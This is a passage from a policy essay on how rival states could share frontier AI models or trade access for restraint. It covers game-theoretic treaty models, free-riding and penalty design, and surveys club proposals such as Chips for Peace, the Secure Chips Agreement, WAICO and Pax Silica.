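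They have no comparable remedy for unequal armies and industries, but may not need one, because they aim to preserve the existing balance of power, which already includes those inequalities. They want to prevent one country from suddenly leaping ahead, and a shared model would reach both armed forces at the same time. Still, one side might adopt it faster. Katzke and Futerman observe that with AI at roughly human level, a state might gain its advantage from spreading the technology through its economy rather than from developing it first.

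Another worry is that the recipient will use the shared model to write code and plan experiments, build a better model, and keep it to itself. A reciprocal agreement would require the recipient to share the improved model, so the provider would benefit from research it did not fund. Goldstein and Salib therefore regard leaks between American and Chinese researchers as an advantage of the joint laboratory. This reply depends entirely on reciprocity, because if the recipient can hide its best work, the provider has helped a competitor overtake it.

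Sharing also gives more people access to dangerous capabilities. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American research institute, describes current models as the most powerful hacking weapons ever created and expresses doubt that China would keep robust safety commitments. Even an honest recipient is another target for thieves. If two countries each have a 5 per cent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is 9.75 per cent.

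How much exposure sharing adds depends on how far behind the recipient is. A rival six months behind would soon have the capability anyway, so sharing adds only about six months of exposure and lets the provider pass on its security methods at the same time. For a recipient five years behind, it adds about five years. Exposure is therefore a weaker objection to sharing with China than with most other countries, and it is weakest when the provider's lead is small.

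Finally, developers may invest less if their rivals receive everything they make. For example, a model might cost $5 billion to train and bring its country $4 billion in civilian benefits and $3 billion from being ahead. The country would build the model if it could keep it, but not if it had to share it at once. Goldstein and Salib propose that both governments pay for the joint laboratory, so that each would need to recover only part of the cost. In this example, if they split the cost equally, each country would pay $2.5 billion, which is less than the $4 billion in civilian benefits.

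Some loss of investment may also be welcome, because the money countries spend purely to stay ahead is part of what makes the race dangerous. The loss is more serious if it affects projects with large civilian benefits, or if each government waits for the other to pay.

### Trading smaller benefits for restraint

A country can also offer a rival something less than its best model and ask for restraint in return. Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* calls this "strategic benefit-sharing". The United States might offer China narrow models that mainly help with defence, such as protection against biological weapons, if China commits to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal the weights of American models. It could also offer money, or monitored access to a general model.

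Justen lists several ways to limit what the recipient gains. The provider could share models one to three generations old, train them to refuse dangerous requests, restrict their speed or the number of copies running at once, or offer only access it can withdraw. Justen distinguishes such benefit-sharing from "power-sharing", which significantly strengthens the recipient relative to the provider. Unmonitored access to America's best models would be power-sharing.

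The two proposals rely on different premises:

| Premise | Sharing frontier models | Trading benefits for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Racing is too dangerous | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Disarmament costs too much | Keeps it | Drops it for the riskiest development |
| Copying costs the owner nothing | Keeps it | Does not need it, since money and compute can serve as payment |
| Equal models remove the motive to race | Keeps it | Drops it, since the provider stays ahead |

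The trade avoids most of the objections to sharing frontier models, because the provider keeps its lead and its most dangerous capabilities. But the provider has to persuade the recipient to accept second place. Goldstein and Salib think that China will refuse any pacing deal that makes its second place permanent, and *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* reports that many in China already see American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Justen acknowledges that benefits alone may not persuade Beijing to give up its most advanced AI programme, and that Washington may have to share power.

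Stafford and Trager (2022) use a mathematical model in *The IAEA Solution* to work out when a similar bargain can hold. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and the country behind it, the laggard, agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Shared knowledge has an advantage over money because it keeps the laggard able to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal. When the reward for winning is high, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A laggard far behind poses too little threat for the leader to offer a deal, while one that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to accept one.

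Goldstein and Salib claim that a close race is the best time for a truce. A close race suits an exchange of models, because two nearly equal countries can trade without either accepting a lower position. A trade for restraint is better suited to a moderate gap, because it requires the laggard to stop.

Justen warns that trading for restraint might lead a country to speed up its AI programme so that it gets more in return for stopping. Sharing defensive technology can also be destabilising. If missile defences become good enough, their owner may no longer fear retaliation, and the other side may lose confidence in its deterrent.

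Other proposals involve neither sharing frontier models nor slowing development. Zhang and Du, in the article from the University of Technology Sydney, argue that the United States can cooperate with China on AI safety without doing either, and without trusting it, because both countries want to contain cyber incidents before they spread. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests exchanging information about emerging threats and methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or escaping human control. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), the risks of such work depend on the area, particularly on how far it would advance dangerous capabilities. These proposals require little more than a shared danger, but they would not change the AI race.

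### Two states, one with twice the compute

Suppose State A has two million AI chips and State B has one million, and A's model does one and a half times as much useful work per chip as B's. If a state's AI power is its number of chips multiplied by the work each does, A has 3 units and B has 1. After A shares its model, B has 1.5 units. Sharing has reduced A's advantage from 3:1 to 2:1, but sharing more models cannot close the rest of the gap.

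Goldstein and Salib's argument requires only that neither state can overpower the other, not that the two be equal. If A needed a three-to-one advantage to defeat B's defences, sharing would remove the threat. If two to one were enough, A could still dominate B, and B would have strong reason to keep racing, but for chips instead of models. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists or where it lies.

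A's real advantage could also be larger or smaller than its lead in chips. If each state does its most valuable work first, A's second million chips will add less than its first million. If AI progress makes further progress faster, they could add more. B might also have a bigger army or more factories than A, so B could be the stronger state once both have the same model.

The comparison also depends on how many chips each state uses for training. Suppose A uses half its chips to train new models, while B receives every model and trains none. Each state then has one million chips for inference, so their everyday capacity is equal, although A does all the research. In a crisis, A could stop training and run twice as many copies as B. A would have to give B 500,000 chips to make their capacity equal in that situation.

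## Free-riding on shared AI

A bargain between two rivals fails when one of them breaks it. When many countries share AI, cooperation can also fail because each leaves the burden to the others. Free-riding means enjoying a benefit without sharing the expense or restraint it requires. A country can free-ride on the money others spend on training, on their restraint in developing dangerous systems, or on their work monitoring and punishing violators.

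### Training costs, restraint and enforcement

In the earlier hypothetical example, ten countries each pay $0.7 billion to share a model for a year, of which $0.5 billion is for training. An eleventh government suspects that the group will eventually publish the weights, so it stays out and later runs the model for about $0.2 billion a year. The members can prevent this by keeping the weights closed and charging a price for access that includes a share of the training cost. This works well, but only while no outsider has a copy of the weights.

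When governments limit AI development to reduce the risk of disaster, they cannot exclude free-riders from the added safety. Suppose the United States and China both stop training models that can do AI research without human help, because they fear losing control of them. A third government with a large data centre keeps training such models. It benefits from the lower risk as much as the two leaders do, and it catches up with them while they wait. They can withhold something else, such as access to their existing models, but this will change the third government's mind only if that access is worth more to it than continuing the training.

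Countries can also free-ride on enforcement. Suppose ten countries agree to stop selling chips to any state that passes on a shared model's weights. Nine of them pay for inspectors and give up sales to a violator, while the tenth sends no inspectors, keeps selling, and picks up the customers the others have turned away. As long as the nine keep up the pressure, the tenth is as safe from leaked models as they are. The nine can partly solve this by withholding their inspection reports from the tenth, but they can't deny it the benefit of deterrence. They could also punish it for not enforcing the agreement, but each would rather leave that to the others.

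Many proposals therefore offer access to a model, which a provider can withhold, in return for restraint and enforcement, which benefit everyone.

### Why small groups cooperate more easily

No world government can make countries pay for shared AI, so an agreement will last only if each member gains by staying in it. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) concludes that small groups are better than large ones at getting members to contribute to a common interest, because each member receives a larger share of what its own contribution achieves. Large groups usually need "selective incentives", which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed.

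The members' sizes also matter, as in Olson's "privileged group". In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) predicted that the members of a military alliance will together spend too little, and that larger members will pay more than their proportional share. They supported this with data from NATO and the United Nations. An American-led AI alliance would probably follow the same pattern if every member got the models regardless of what it paid. The United States would train them for its own reasons, so a small ally would have little incentive to contribute.

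In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) worked out how small a group of countries has to be for a treaty to be self-enforcing. In such a treaty, no country gains by leaving or cheating, and the members would want to carry out the punishments they threaten.

In one of his examples, five countries can each act against a shared problem. A country that acts loses 4 and gives a benefit of 3 to every country, including itself, so none will act alone. If all five act, each gets (5 × 3) − 4 = 11. Yet only two countries sign the treaty. Each of them gets (2 × 3) − 4 = 2, while each of the three outsiders gets 6 without acting. An outsider that joined would get (3 × 3) − 4 = 5, so it stays out. Neither signatory leaves, because the other would then stop acting too and both would get nothing.

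The larger treaty fails because members would hurt themselves by punishing a deserter. If all five signed and one then left, the other four could threaten to stop acting as well. But they would get 8 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping, so the deserter would not believe the threat.

If a country that acts pays *c* and gives *d* to every country, the largest number of countries that can sustain full cooperation is

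*N* = 1 + *c*/*d*,

rounded down. Here that is 1 + 4/3, or two countries. When *c* is 149 and *d* is 1, all 150 countries in another of Barrett's examples can cooperate, since the remaining 149 would lose nothing by stopping if one left. But each country then gains only 1 from the whole arrangement. Barrett concludes that worldwide treaties hold only where the total gain from cooperating is small.

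This is encouraging for AI as long as only two countries can build the most dangerous systems. In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain cooperation if they are patient enough and each can see what the other does. If cheaper compute let ten countries build such systems, restraint would be much harder to organise. Barrett also assumes that countries are identical. In practice they differ, so a treaty that kept the United States and China in could survive even if many small countries stayed out.

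### Best effort, combined effort and weakest member

The number of countries that must cooperate also depends on the type of good. Barrett (2007), in *Why cooperate?*, sorts global public goods by how countries' contributions combine. If three countries put in 9, 5 and 2 units of effort, the world gets 9 units of a good that depends on the single best effort, 16 of one that depends on the sum, and 2 of one that depends on the weakest member. In a review of the book, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) gives the examples of asteroid deflection (best effort), ozone layer protection (sum) and polio eradication (weakest member).

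Frontier capability is closest to a "single best effort" good. One country can train the best model and everyone else can use it, and the second-best model adds little. Anomaly points out that the world may still get too few such goods, because each country able to supply one would prefer another to pay. Countries are instead competing to supply frontier AI, because the supplier can charge for access and gains the lead. Free-riding on training costs matters more to the members of a joint project than to the total amount of capability in the world.

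Blomquist and colleagues give examples of proofs, standards and careless developers, which suggest that safety combines all three types. They add that governments hesitate to pay for safety when a rival might spend the same money on offensive capabilities. They also warn that calling safety a global public good could dilute the responsibility of the few states and companies that cause most of the risk. A leading developer could then wait for others to act.

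Non-proliferation, meaning keeping dangerous models from spreading, depends on the member with the weakest security. If ten countries hold a model's weights and nine guard them perfectly, a leak from the tenth can still put the model in anybody's hands. Free-riding is less tempting here than with goods that depend on the sum of everyone's contributions, because a country that lets its security slip lowers its own protection along with everyone else's. The weakest member is more likely to lack money and skilled staff, or not to mind if the model spreads, than to be free-riding. Lack of money is simple to fix, because richer members have an interest in paying for the poorer one's security. If a member doesn't mind the model spreading, the others can offer a reward, threaten a penalty, or refuse to give it the weights.

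### What small tariffs changed in a climate model

The most detailed study of how penalties on outsiders could work comes from climate policy. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) starts with countries that each consider only the damage they suffer themselves. If the world consisted of ten equal countries, each would set its carbon price (the charge for emitting a ton of carbon dioxide) at a tenth of the efficient level. Given the actual sizes of countries' economies, the average price would be about 12 per cent of the efficient level.

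Voluntary coalitions improve on this only slightly. When countries are identical, stable coalitions have just two or three members. Each new member raises the carbon price the group agrees on, which makes it more tempting to leave and benefit from the others' efforts. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level.

Nordhaus then modeled 15 regions, including the United States, the European Union, China and India. Members of a "Climate Club" adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 per cent. For each version, a computer repeatedly chose random groups of regions and let them join or leave if they benefited. It stopped when it found no group that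 would gain by switching or when the membership began to cycle.

No region joined Nordhaus's simulated climate club when there was no tariff on non-members. The coalition also collapsed when he started from the membership of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and left out penalties. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, tariffs of 2 per cent or more secured full participation. At $50, a tariff of at least 5 per cent secured more than 90 per cent of the possible gains. At $100, the club achieved very little except at the highest tariffs, because deep cuts in emissions cost far more than shallow ones but the penalty for staying out does not rise to match.

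With a carbon price of $25 and the other rich countries already in the club, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off if there were no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off with a 4 per cent tariff. Of that $52.3 billion difference, $15.6 billion comes from escaping the other members' tariffs and $36.7 billion from imposing tariffs on non-members. Because members profit from imposing the tariff, their threat to do so is credible, unlike in Barrett's example, where the punishers hurt themselves.

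That profit depends on the assumption that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation, but a government facing the tariffs might ignore the new law. He also presents the model as an extended example rather than a plan for a treaty.

There is some evidence that penalizing countries outside an agreement encourages them to join. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade with non-members, and nearly every country has joined. The Kyoto Protocol had no such penalty. Anomaly cautions that the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol had cheap substitutes, whereas replacing fossil fuels was expensive. The trade restrictions may have worked partly because countries had little resistance to joining, much as Nordhaus's tariffs work best at low carbon prices.

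### How far the comparison with AI goes

Access to frontier models could be used as leverage in the same way as access to markets. It is valuable, a provider can withhold it, and it is separate from the restraint the provider wants in return. Nordhaus's results suggest that the threat of losing access could persuade countries to accept rules that impose little burden, such as testing models before release or securing model weights properly. The threat would be much less likely to persuade a country with its own frontier developers to stop building better models.

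Most countries have no such developers. They give up little by promising not to build dangerous systems, so they might make the promise in return for modest access. Their membership would help prevent leaks and isolate violators, but it would hardly slow development, and a club with 150 members could still lack the country whose restraint mattered most.

Unlike a tariff, which brings in revenue, cutting off a customer's access as a penalty loses the provider sales and may drive the customer to a rival supplier. Each provider would therefore prefer that the others do the punishing, so the free-rider problem recurs in enforcement.

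Partial participation may also be worth less for AI than for climate. A climate club that covers most of the world's emissions prevents a good part of the damage, but an agreement to contain a dangerous model might prevent almost nothing if one participant leaks it. Nordhaus's model leaves out sudden catastrophic thresholds, and he acknowledges that they would raise different problems for treaty design.

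*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay on artificial general intelligence, argues that the temptation to break an agreement on AI could remain as strong as it was at the start, whereas the reward for overfishing shrinks as stocks decline. Countries can also see fish stocks shrinking, and they have many chances to punish each other and try again. An AI lead doesn't run out with use and may grow, rivals cannot easily see it, and the race might end before anyone can be punished. But the essay adds that if racing makes a developer likely to lose control of its system, the reward for cheating is smaller than it appears, and governments that understood this would have less reason to cheat.

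### Joining an agreement and keeping its rules

Barrett's model suggests that persuading countries to join is harder than making them comply. The worst that members can do to a country that cheats is to treat it as though it had left, so a threat that keeps countries from leaving will also keep them from cheating. But this assumes everybody can see what each country does. A country that joins an AI agreement could break it in secret, so compliance needs a separate condition from participation.

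Both conditions appear in a simple model of AI developers that can also be applied to states. A participant can join and follow the rules, join and secretly cheat, or stay out. All the values are illustrative, and the amounts could be in billions of euros.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *V* | Value of membership | 0.48 |
| *C* | Cost of following the rules | 0.20 |
| *G* | Extra gain from cheating | 0.35 |
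| *H* | Cost of hiding the cheating | 0.10 |
| *p*₁ | Chance that a cheat receives the penalty | 0.50 |
| *p*₀ | Chance that an honest member receives it by mistake | 0.06 |
| *F* | Size of the penalty | To be chosen |

An honest member expects *V* − *C* − *p*₀*F*. A cheat avoids the cost of the rules and expects *V* + *G* − *H* − *p*₁*F*. Staying out brings zero. Following the rules is better than cheating when

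(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *F* > *G* + *C* − *H*,

and joining honestly is better than staying out when

*V* − *C* − *p*₀ × *F* > 0.

With the values in the table, the penalty must be above 0.45 / 0.44 = 1.02 for a country to comply and below 0.28 / 0.06 = 4.67 for it to join. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that careful countries gain an advantage over reckless ones if breaking the rules reliably leaves a country worse off than keeping them.

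A heavier penalty can deter countries from joining because inspectors sometimes punish honest members by mistake. Suppose the chance of this rises from 6 to 20 per cent. Deterring cheats would then take a penalty above 1.5, but honest countries would stay out if it exceeded 1.4, so no penalty would work. Catching more cheats avoids this conflict as long as it doesn't also produce more false accusations, but a more suspicious inspector may do both.

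Membership is also worth more when more of the world's AI capacity is inside the agreement. In the model, *V* is 0.8 times the share of frontier capacity that has joined and that inspectors can credibly verify. The table assumes a share of 0.6. At a penalty of 1.46, which leaves an equal margin for joining and for complying, honest membership pays only when the share exceeds

(0.20 + 0.06 × 1.46) / 0.8 = 0.36.

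A penalty of 4 would raise this threshold to 0.55. An agreement with severe penalties therefore needs more participants before it attracts others, which is a reason to start with the countries that have most of the capacity.

For states, the model's zero payoff for staying out is too simple, because an outsider can free-ride on the members' restraint. Let that free ride be worth *B*, and let *T* be a penalty for staying out, such as Nordhaus's tariff or the loss of access to a model. The condition for joining becomes

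*V* − *C* − *p*₀ × *F* > *B* − *T*.

If *B* is 0.1 and outsiders face no penalty, the largest penalty that honest members will accept falls from 4.67 to 3. If *B* is more than about 0.22, no penalty for cheating can make a country both join and comply. The members then have to increase the penalty for staying out or the benefit of joining, because a higher penalty for cheating would make joining even less attractive.

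Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies a similar pair of conditions to two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development. The punishment for a secret advance is that the other country resumes development too, so negotiators choose how much monitoring to pay for rather than the size of a fine. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from a pause and 1.0 from an open race, before paying for monitoring. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if the other country finds out in time. A 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to remove the gain from cheating, since

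(0.32 × 1.0) + (0.68 × 3.2) ≈ 2.5.

Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months to discover a secret advance before the follower catches up, and sufficient monitoring costs each country about 0.86. But the supply of compute keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that cheats could catch up faster each month. After two years, the leader would have less than six months to respond. Monitoring must intensify to detect cheating in time, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the pause is worth. The pause could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but it could not begin if monitoring cost twice as much.

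Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. Even when both conditions hold, cooperation is not the only stable outcome in the model, because both governments will race if each expects the other to.

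## Proposals for clubs and for universal sharing

Access to AI can give a country a reason for restraint only if a provider can withhold it. Several proposals therefore make advanced AI a benefit of membership and set conditions for joining. Others would admit every state, on the grounds that all countries should have a say in such an important technology. Membership requirements range from paying an annual fee to giving up the development of better models.

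### Clubs that control the supply of chips

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed a club led by the United States and its democratic allies. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and coordinating export controls so that non-members could not undercut the first two commitments.

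The benefits compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the export controls protect them from competitors with laxer rules. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them, reserved inference capacity, support for domestic expertise, and cash. The countries that gain most from AI would have to contribute. Each government would write the common standards into its own law. International inspectors and other members would check that it had done so, and powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A government that broke the rules would risk being expelled and therefore losing access to frontier chips and software.

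The threat is credible because the likely members control the supply of chips. O'Keefe estimated in 2024 that the United States and its allies contributed more than 90 per cent of the supply chain's value. TSMC, in Taiwan, made about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, was the only producer of the lithography machines needed to make them.

O'Keefe warns that a recipient might leave the club and keep what it had received, such as chips or model weights. The safest benefits for the club to offer are therefore those it can withdraw, such as subsidised remote access.

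He also expects governments to be more lenient with their own security projects than with private companies. There are signs of this in the United States. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. If a club's leader resists limits on its own use of AI, the club will find it harder to impose limits on others.

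Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* limits the bargain to chips. Its proposed Secure Chips Agreement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows exports of nuclear material and equipment only to countries that accept international safeguards. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the standards of an international AI agency. To qualify, a country would have to regulate its frontier developers and keep track of its chips. A country that fell short could qualify later by correcting the problem.

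Belfield suggests building up to this in four phases:

1. Companies report transfers of advanced chips to a registry, which could start with only Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Suppliers document who has held each chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. New chips carry security features, which might verify their location or limit how many can work together.
4. Sellers refuse large orders from countries outside the agency.

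The controls would cover about one in 400,000 of the world's chips, so they would not affect phones or laptops. Belfield argues that countries cannot escape the controls by stockpiling, because chips become outdated within a few years or even months. A country that lost its supply would fall behind the frontier, though it could still run the models it already had.

The main benefit of membership is permission to buy. Poorer countries would need help to use that permission, and Belfield leaves this help to the agency's work on wider access. He expects some governments to object, as they have to the NPT, that the agreement divides states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. He says the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both large buyers, might resent this division. He replies that American export controls already affect the whole world, and that his agreement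 would at least give excluded countries, including China, a way to have them relaxed.

### Certifying countries and restricting their trade

A club can also enforce its standards by restricting access to its markets. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies or models, as meeting minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling chips to those countries.

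Certified countries would keep access to one another's markets. The organisation could monitor companies for governments that lack the staff to do it, and it or another body would help spread safe AI technology. National regulators would normally deal with developers directly, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn the developers' secrets.

To address free-riding on enforcement, Trager and colleagues also propose letting a country keep its certificate only if its own law contains the import ban. If Japan, for example, kept buying software from an uncertified country after the other members had stopped, it would lose its own certificate, and the other members' laws would then block Japanese goods that use AI. Members would therefore need to coordinate to stop enforcing the rules, rather than to keep enforcing them.

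The import ban would be difficult to apply. Customs officers can recognise a crate of chips, but they cannot tell by looking whether an engine part was designed with a forbidden model. The ban would probably work best against products that openly supply AI, such as chatbots and cloud services. Its force also depends on how much of the world economy takes part. If members buy only a tenth of a country's AI-related exports, the country can lose at most that tenth.

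Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start the system and admit others over time. The group's existence would put pressure on the wider negotiations, because a government that blocks a global agreement may be shut out of the smaller one.

### A coalition of democracies or a halt led by two rivals

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly, and deny adversaries chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support of the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. Amodei hoped that the remaining adversaries would eventually find themselves isolated and accept the same bargain.

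O'Keefe would ask recipients to pass safety laws, which an autocracy could also do, and he leaves open whether autocracies should be allowed to join. Amodei would ask recipients to side with the democracies. His plan also requires the democracies to win the AI race by a wide margin, and Katzke and Futerman's work suggests that a rival has most reason to attack when facing such a defeat. Amodei has since called for a joint slowdown.

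Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes putting two rivals, the United States and China, in charge of a halt as the first members of an Executive Council. The agreement would aim to include every country.

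Members would give up training more powerful general models. The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs of more than 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

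In return, members could keep using existing models on supervised chips and develop safe specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Reluctant countries might also be offered security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine the limits on training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After *t* years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take

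10²⁴ / 3^*t*.

This reaches 10²² after about 4.2 years. Without the research ban, developers could by then train an equally capable model without approval.

Outsiders would face harsher treatment than under the other proposals. Members would deny them chips and manufacturing equipment, then turn to sanctions and visa bans, and finally disrupt any project that was approaching superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is necessary because others would soon catch up. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, the next competitor would take perhaps a couple of years. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

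### The United Nations and China's new organisation

The United Nations already includes almost every state, and countries can take part in its work on AI without accepting any conditions. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and was the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building means developing the skills, infrastructure and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI.

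The dialogue has so far produced discussion but no access to AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "locked-in access" for developing countries, but the United Nations has no frontier models to share. A separate 40-member scientific panel reported that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. Its chairs declined to recommend policies because they feared this would politicise the panel's evidence.

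The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that these UN initiatives cannot produce binding rules and that nobody is discussing a UN treaty to regulate AI.

China has gone further and created a treaty organisation. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The next day President Xi Jinping said China was answering the call of the Global South, meaning developing countries, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xinhua described the organisation as a step towards making AI an international public good.

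Any state may apply to join WAICO, and the treaty's only entry requirement is approval by the organisation's Council. Members may leave after giving a year's notice. They pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, with ten classes of payment and a further class for the least developed countries. In return, the organisation is supposed to match countries that need AI with suppliers, help them build capacity, coordinate technical standards and encourage open-source development. None of the functions that Magliveras lists obliges a member to hand over models or chips.

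The voting rules could give a few members control at first. If the Council fails to reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could pass a decision. But the treaty takes effect after only three ratifications. With three members, two would make a quorum, and if one of them abstained, the other could presumably decide alone. Magliveras warns that WAICO could turn into little more than a bilateral arrangement unless others ratify quickly.

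Five more countries (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam) signed at a ceremony on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, according to a foreign ministry briefing in 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The ministry still described the organisation as yet to be set up, so it had not yet delivered its promised benefits.

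At a July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some experts called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and remarked that few African countries had taken part. The criticism about participation seems unfair, since MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African countries among the original 29. The complaint about commitments is stronger, because the treaty's firm obligations mostly concern running and funding the organisation.

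They also observed that China has done more to build capacity abroad through open-weight models than through diplomacy. A ministry in Togo could download Kimi K3 before its government signed any agreement, although it would still need enough chips to run the model. Chinese companies may not always release their models this openly, and some participants saw commercial pressure pushing them towards staged releases and a mix of open and closed models.

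### What existing coalitions have agreed

The closest thing to an American-led club is Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and infrastructure for AI. The US State Department launched it in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven original signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the European Union had joined in June.

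Pax Silica already includes most of the countries that Belfield's plan for a Secure Chips Agreement would need. He names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the main links in the chip supply chain. By the end of June 2026, four of them had signed the Pax Silica declaration, and Taiwan had endorsed its principles in a separate statement.

The declaration is not binding, however, and it covers secure supply chains rather than safety standards for frontier models. In June, 35 countries also signed a joint statement on expanding access to AI and encouraging its use. This comes closer to sharing capabilities, but it too is a statement of intent.

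In November 2026, ten countries signed a follow-up, the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer and misuse of sensitive technology. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Partners agreed to treat protecting critical supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

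The new declaration moves Pax Silica closer to the non-proliferation part of *Chips for Peace*. But it creates five working groups and no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The signatories also do not include Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based.

On 1 July 2026 the State Department invited applications for three Pax Silica projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. They would develop a system for verifying and speeding up shipments of chips, minerals and AI equipment, beginning with a trial at Panama's ports. The system could help track chips, but even the largest grant would fall far short of the cost of training a leading model.

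Tanner and colleagues report that many signatories want reassurance from Washington that they will keep their access to American frontier models, after the US government held back one of Anthropic's. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, notes criticism that the initiative is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in leaving out Canada and Mexico, but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

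The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, deals more directly with access. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and the US government can support selected packages with financing and diplomacy. The programme helps exporters rather than creating a club, since foreign customers buy the technology and get no vote on how the programme works.

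The binding restrictions are in American export control law. Since October 2022 the United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips, and several allies have added controls. The US government can loosen its controls for reasons unrelated to AI safety. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that the government had relaxed them for the United Arab Emirates after Emirati support in the Iran conflict. Belfield would replace this discretion with published conditions, which would make access more predictable but deprive the United States of a diplomatic tool.

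For now, governments can join both camps. Kazakhstan has signed both the Pax Silica declaration and the WAICO agreement. Belonging to both is easy while neither requires much of its members, but it would become harder if Pax Silica adopted Amodei's terms.

### Bargaining power and legitimacy

The proposals differ most in what a country loses by staying outside:

| Proposal | Who may join | What members accept | What outsiders lose |
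|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Most states that accept the rules | Safety laws, benefit-sharing and export controls | Frontier chips, cloud computing and high-risk models |
| Secure Chips Agreement | States that meet the agency's standards | Regulation and chip tracking | Large purchases of advanced chips |
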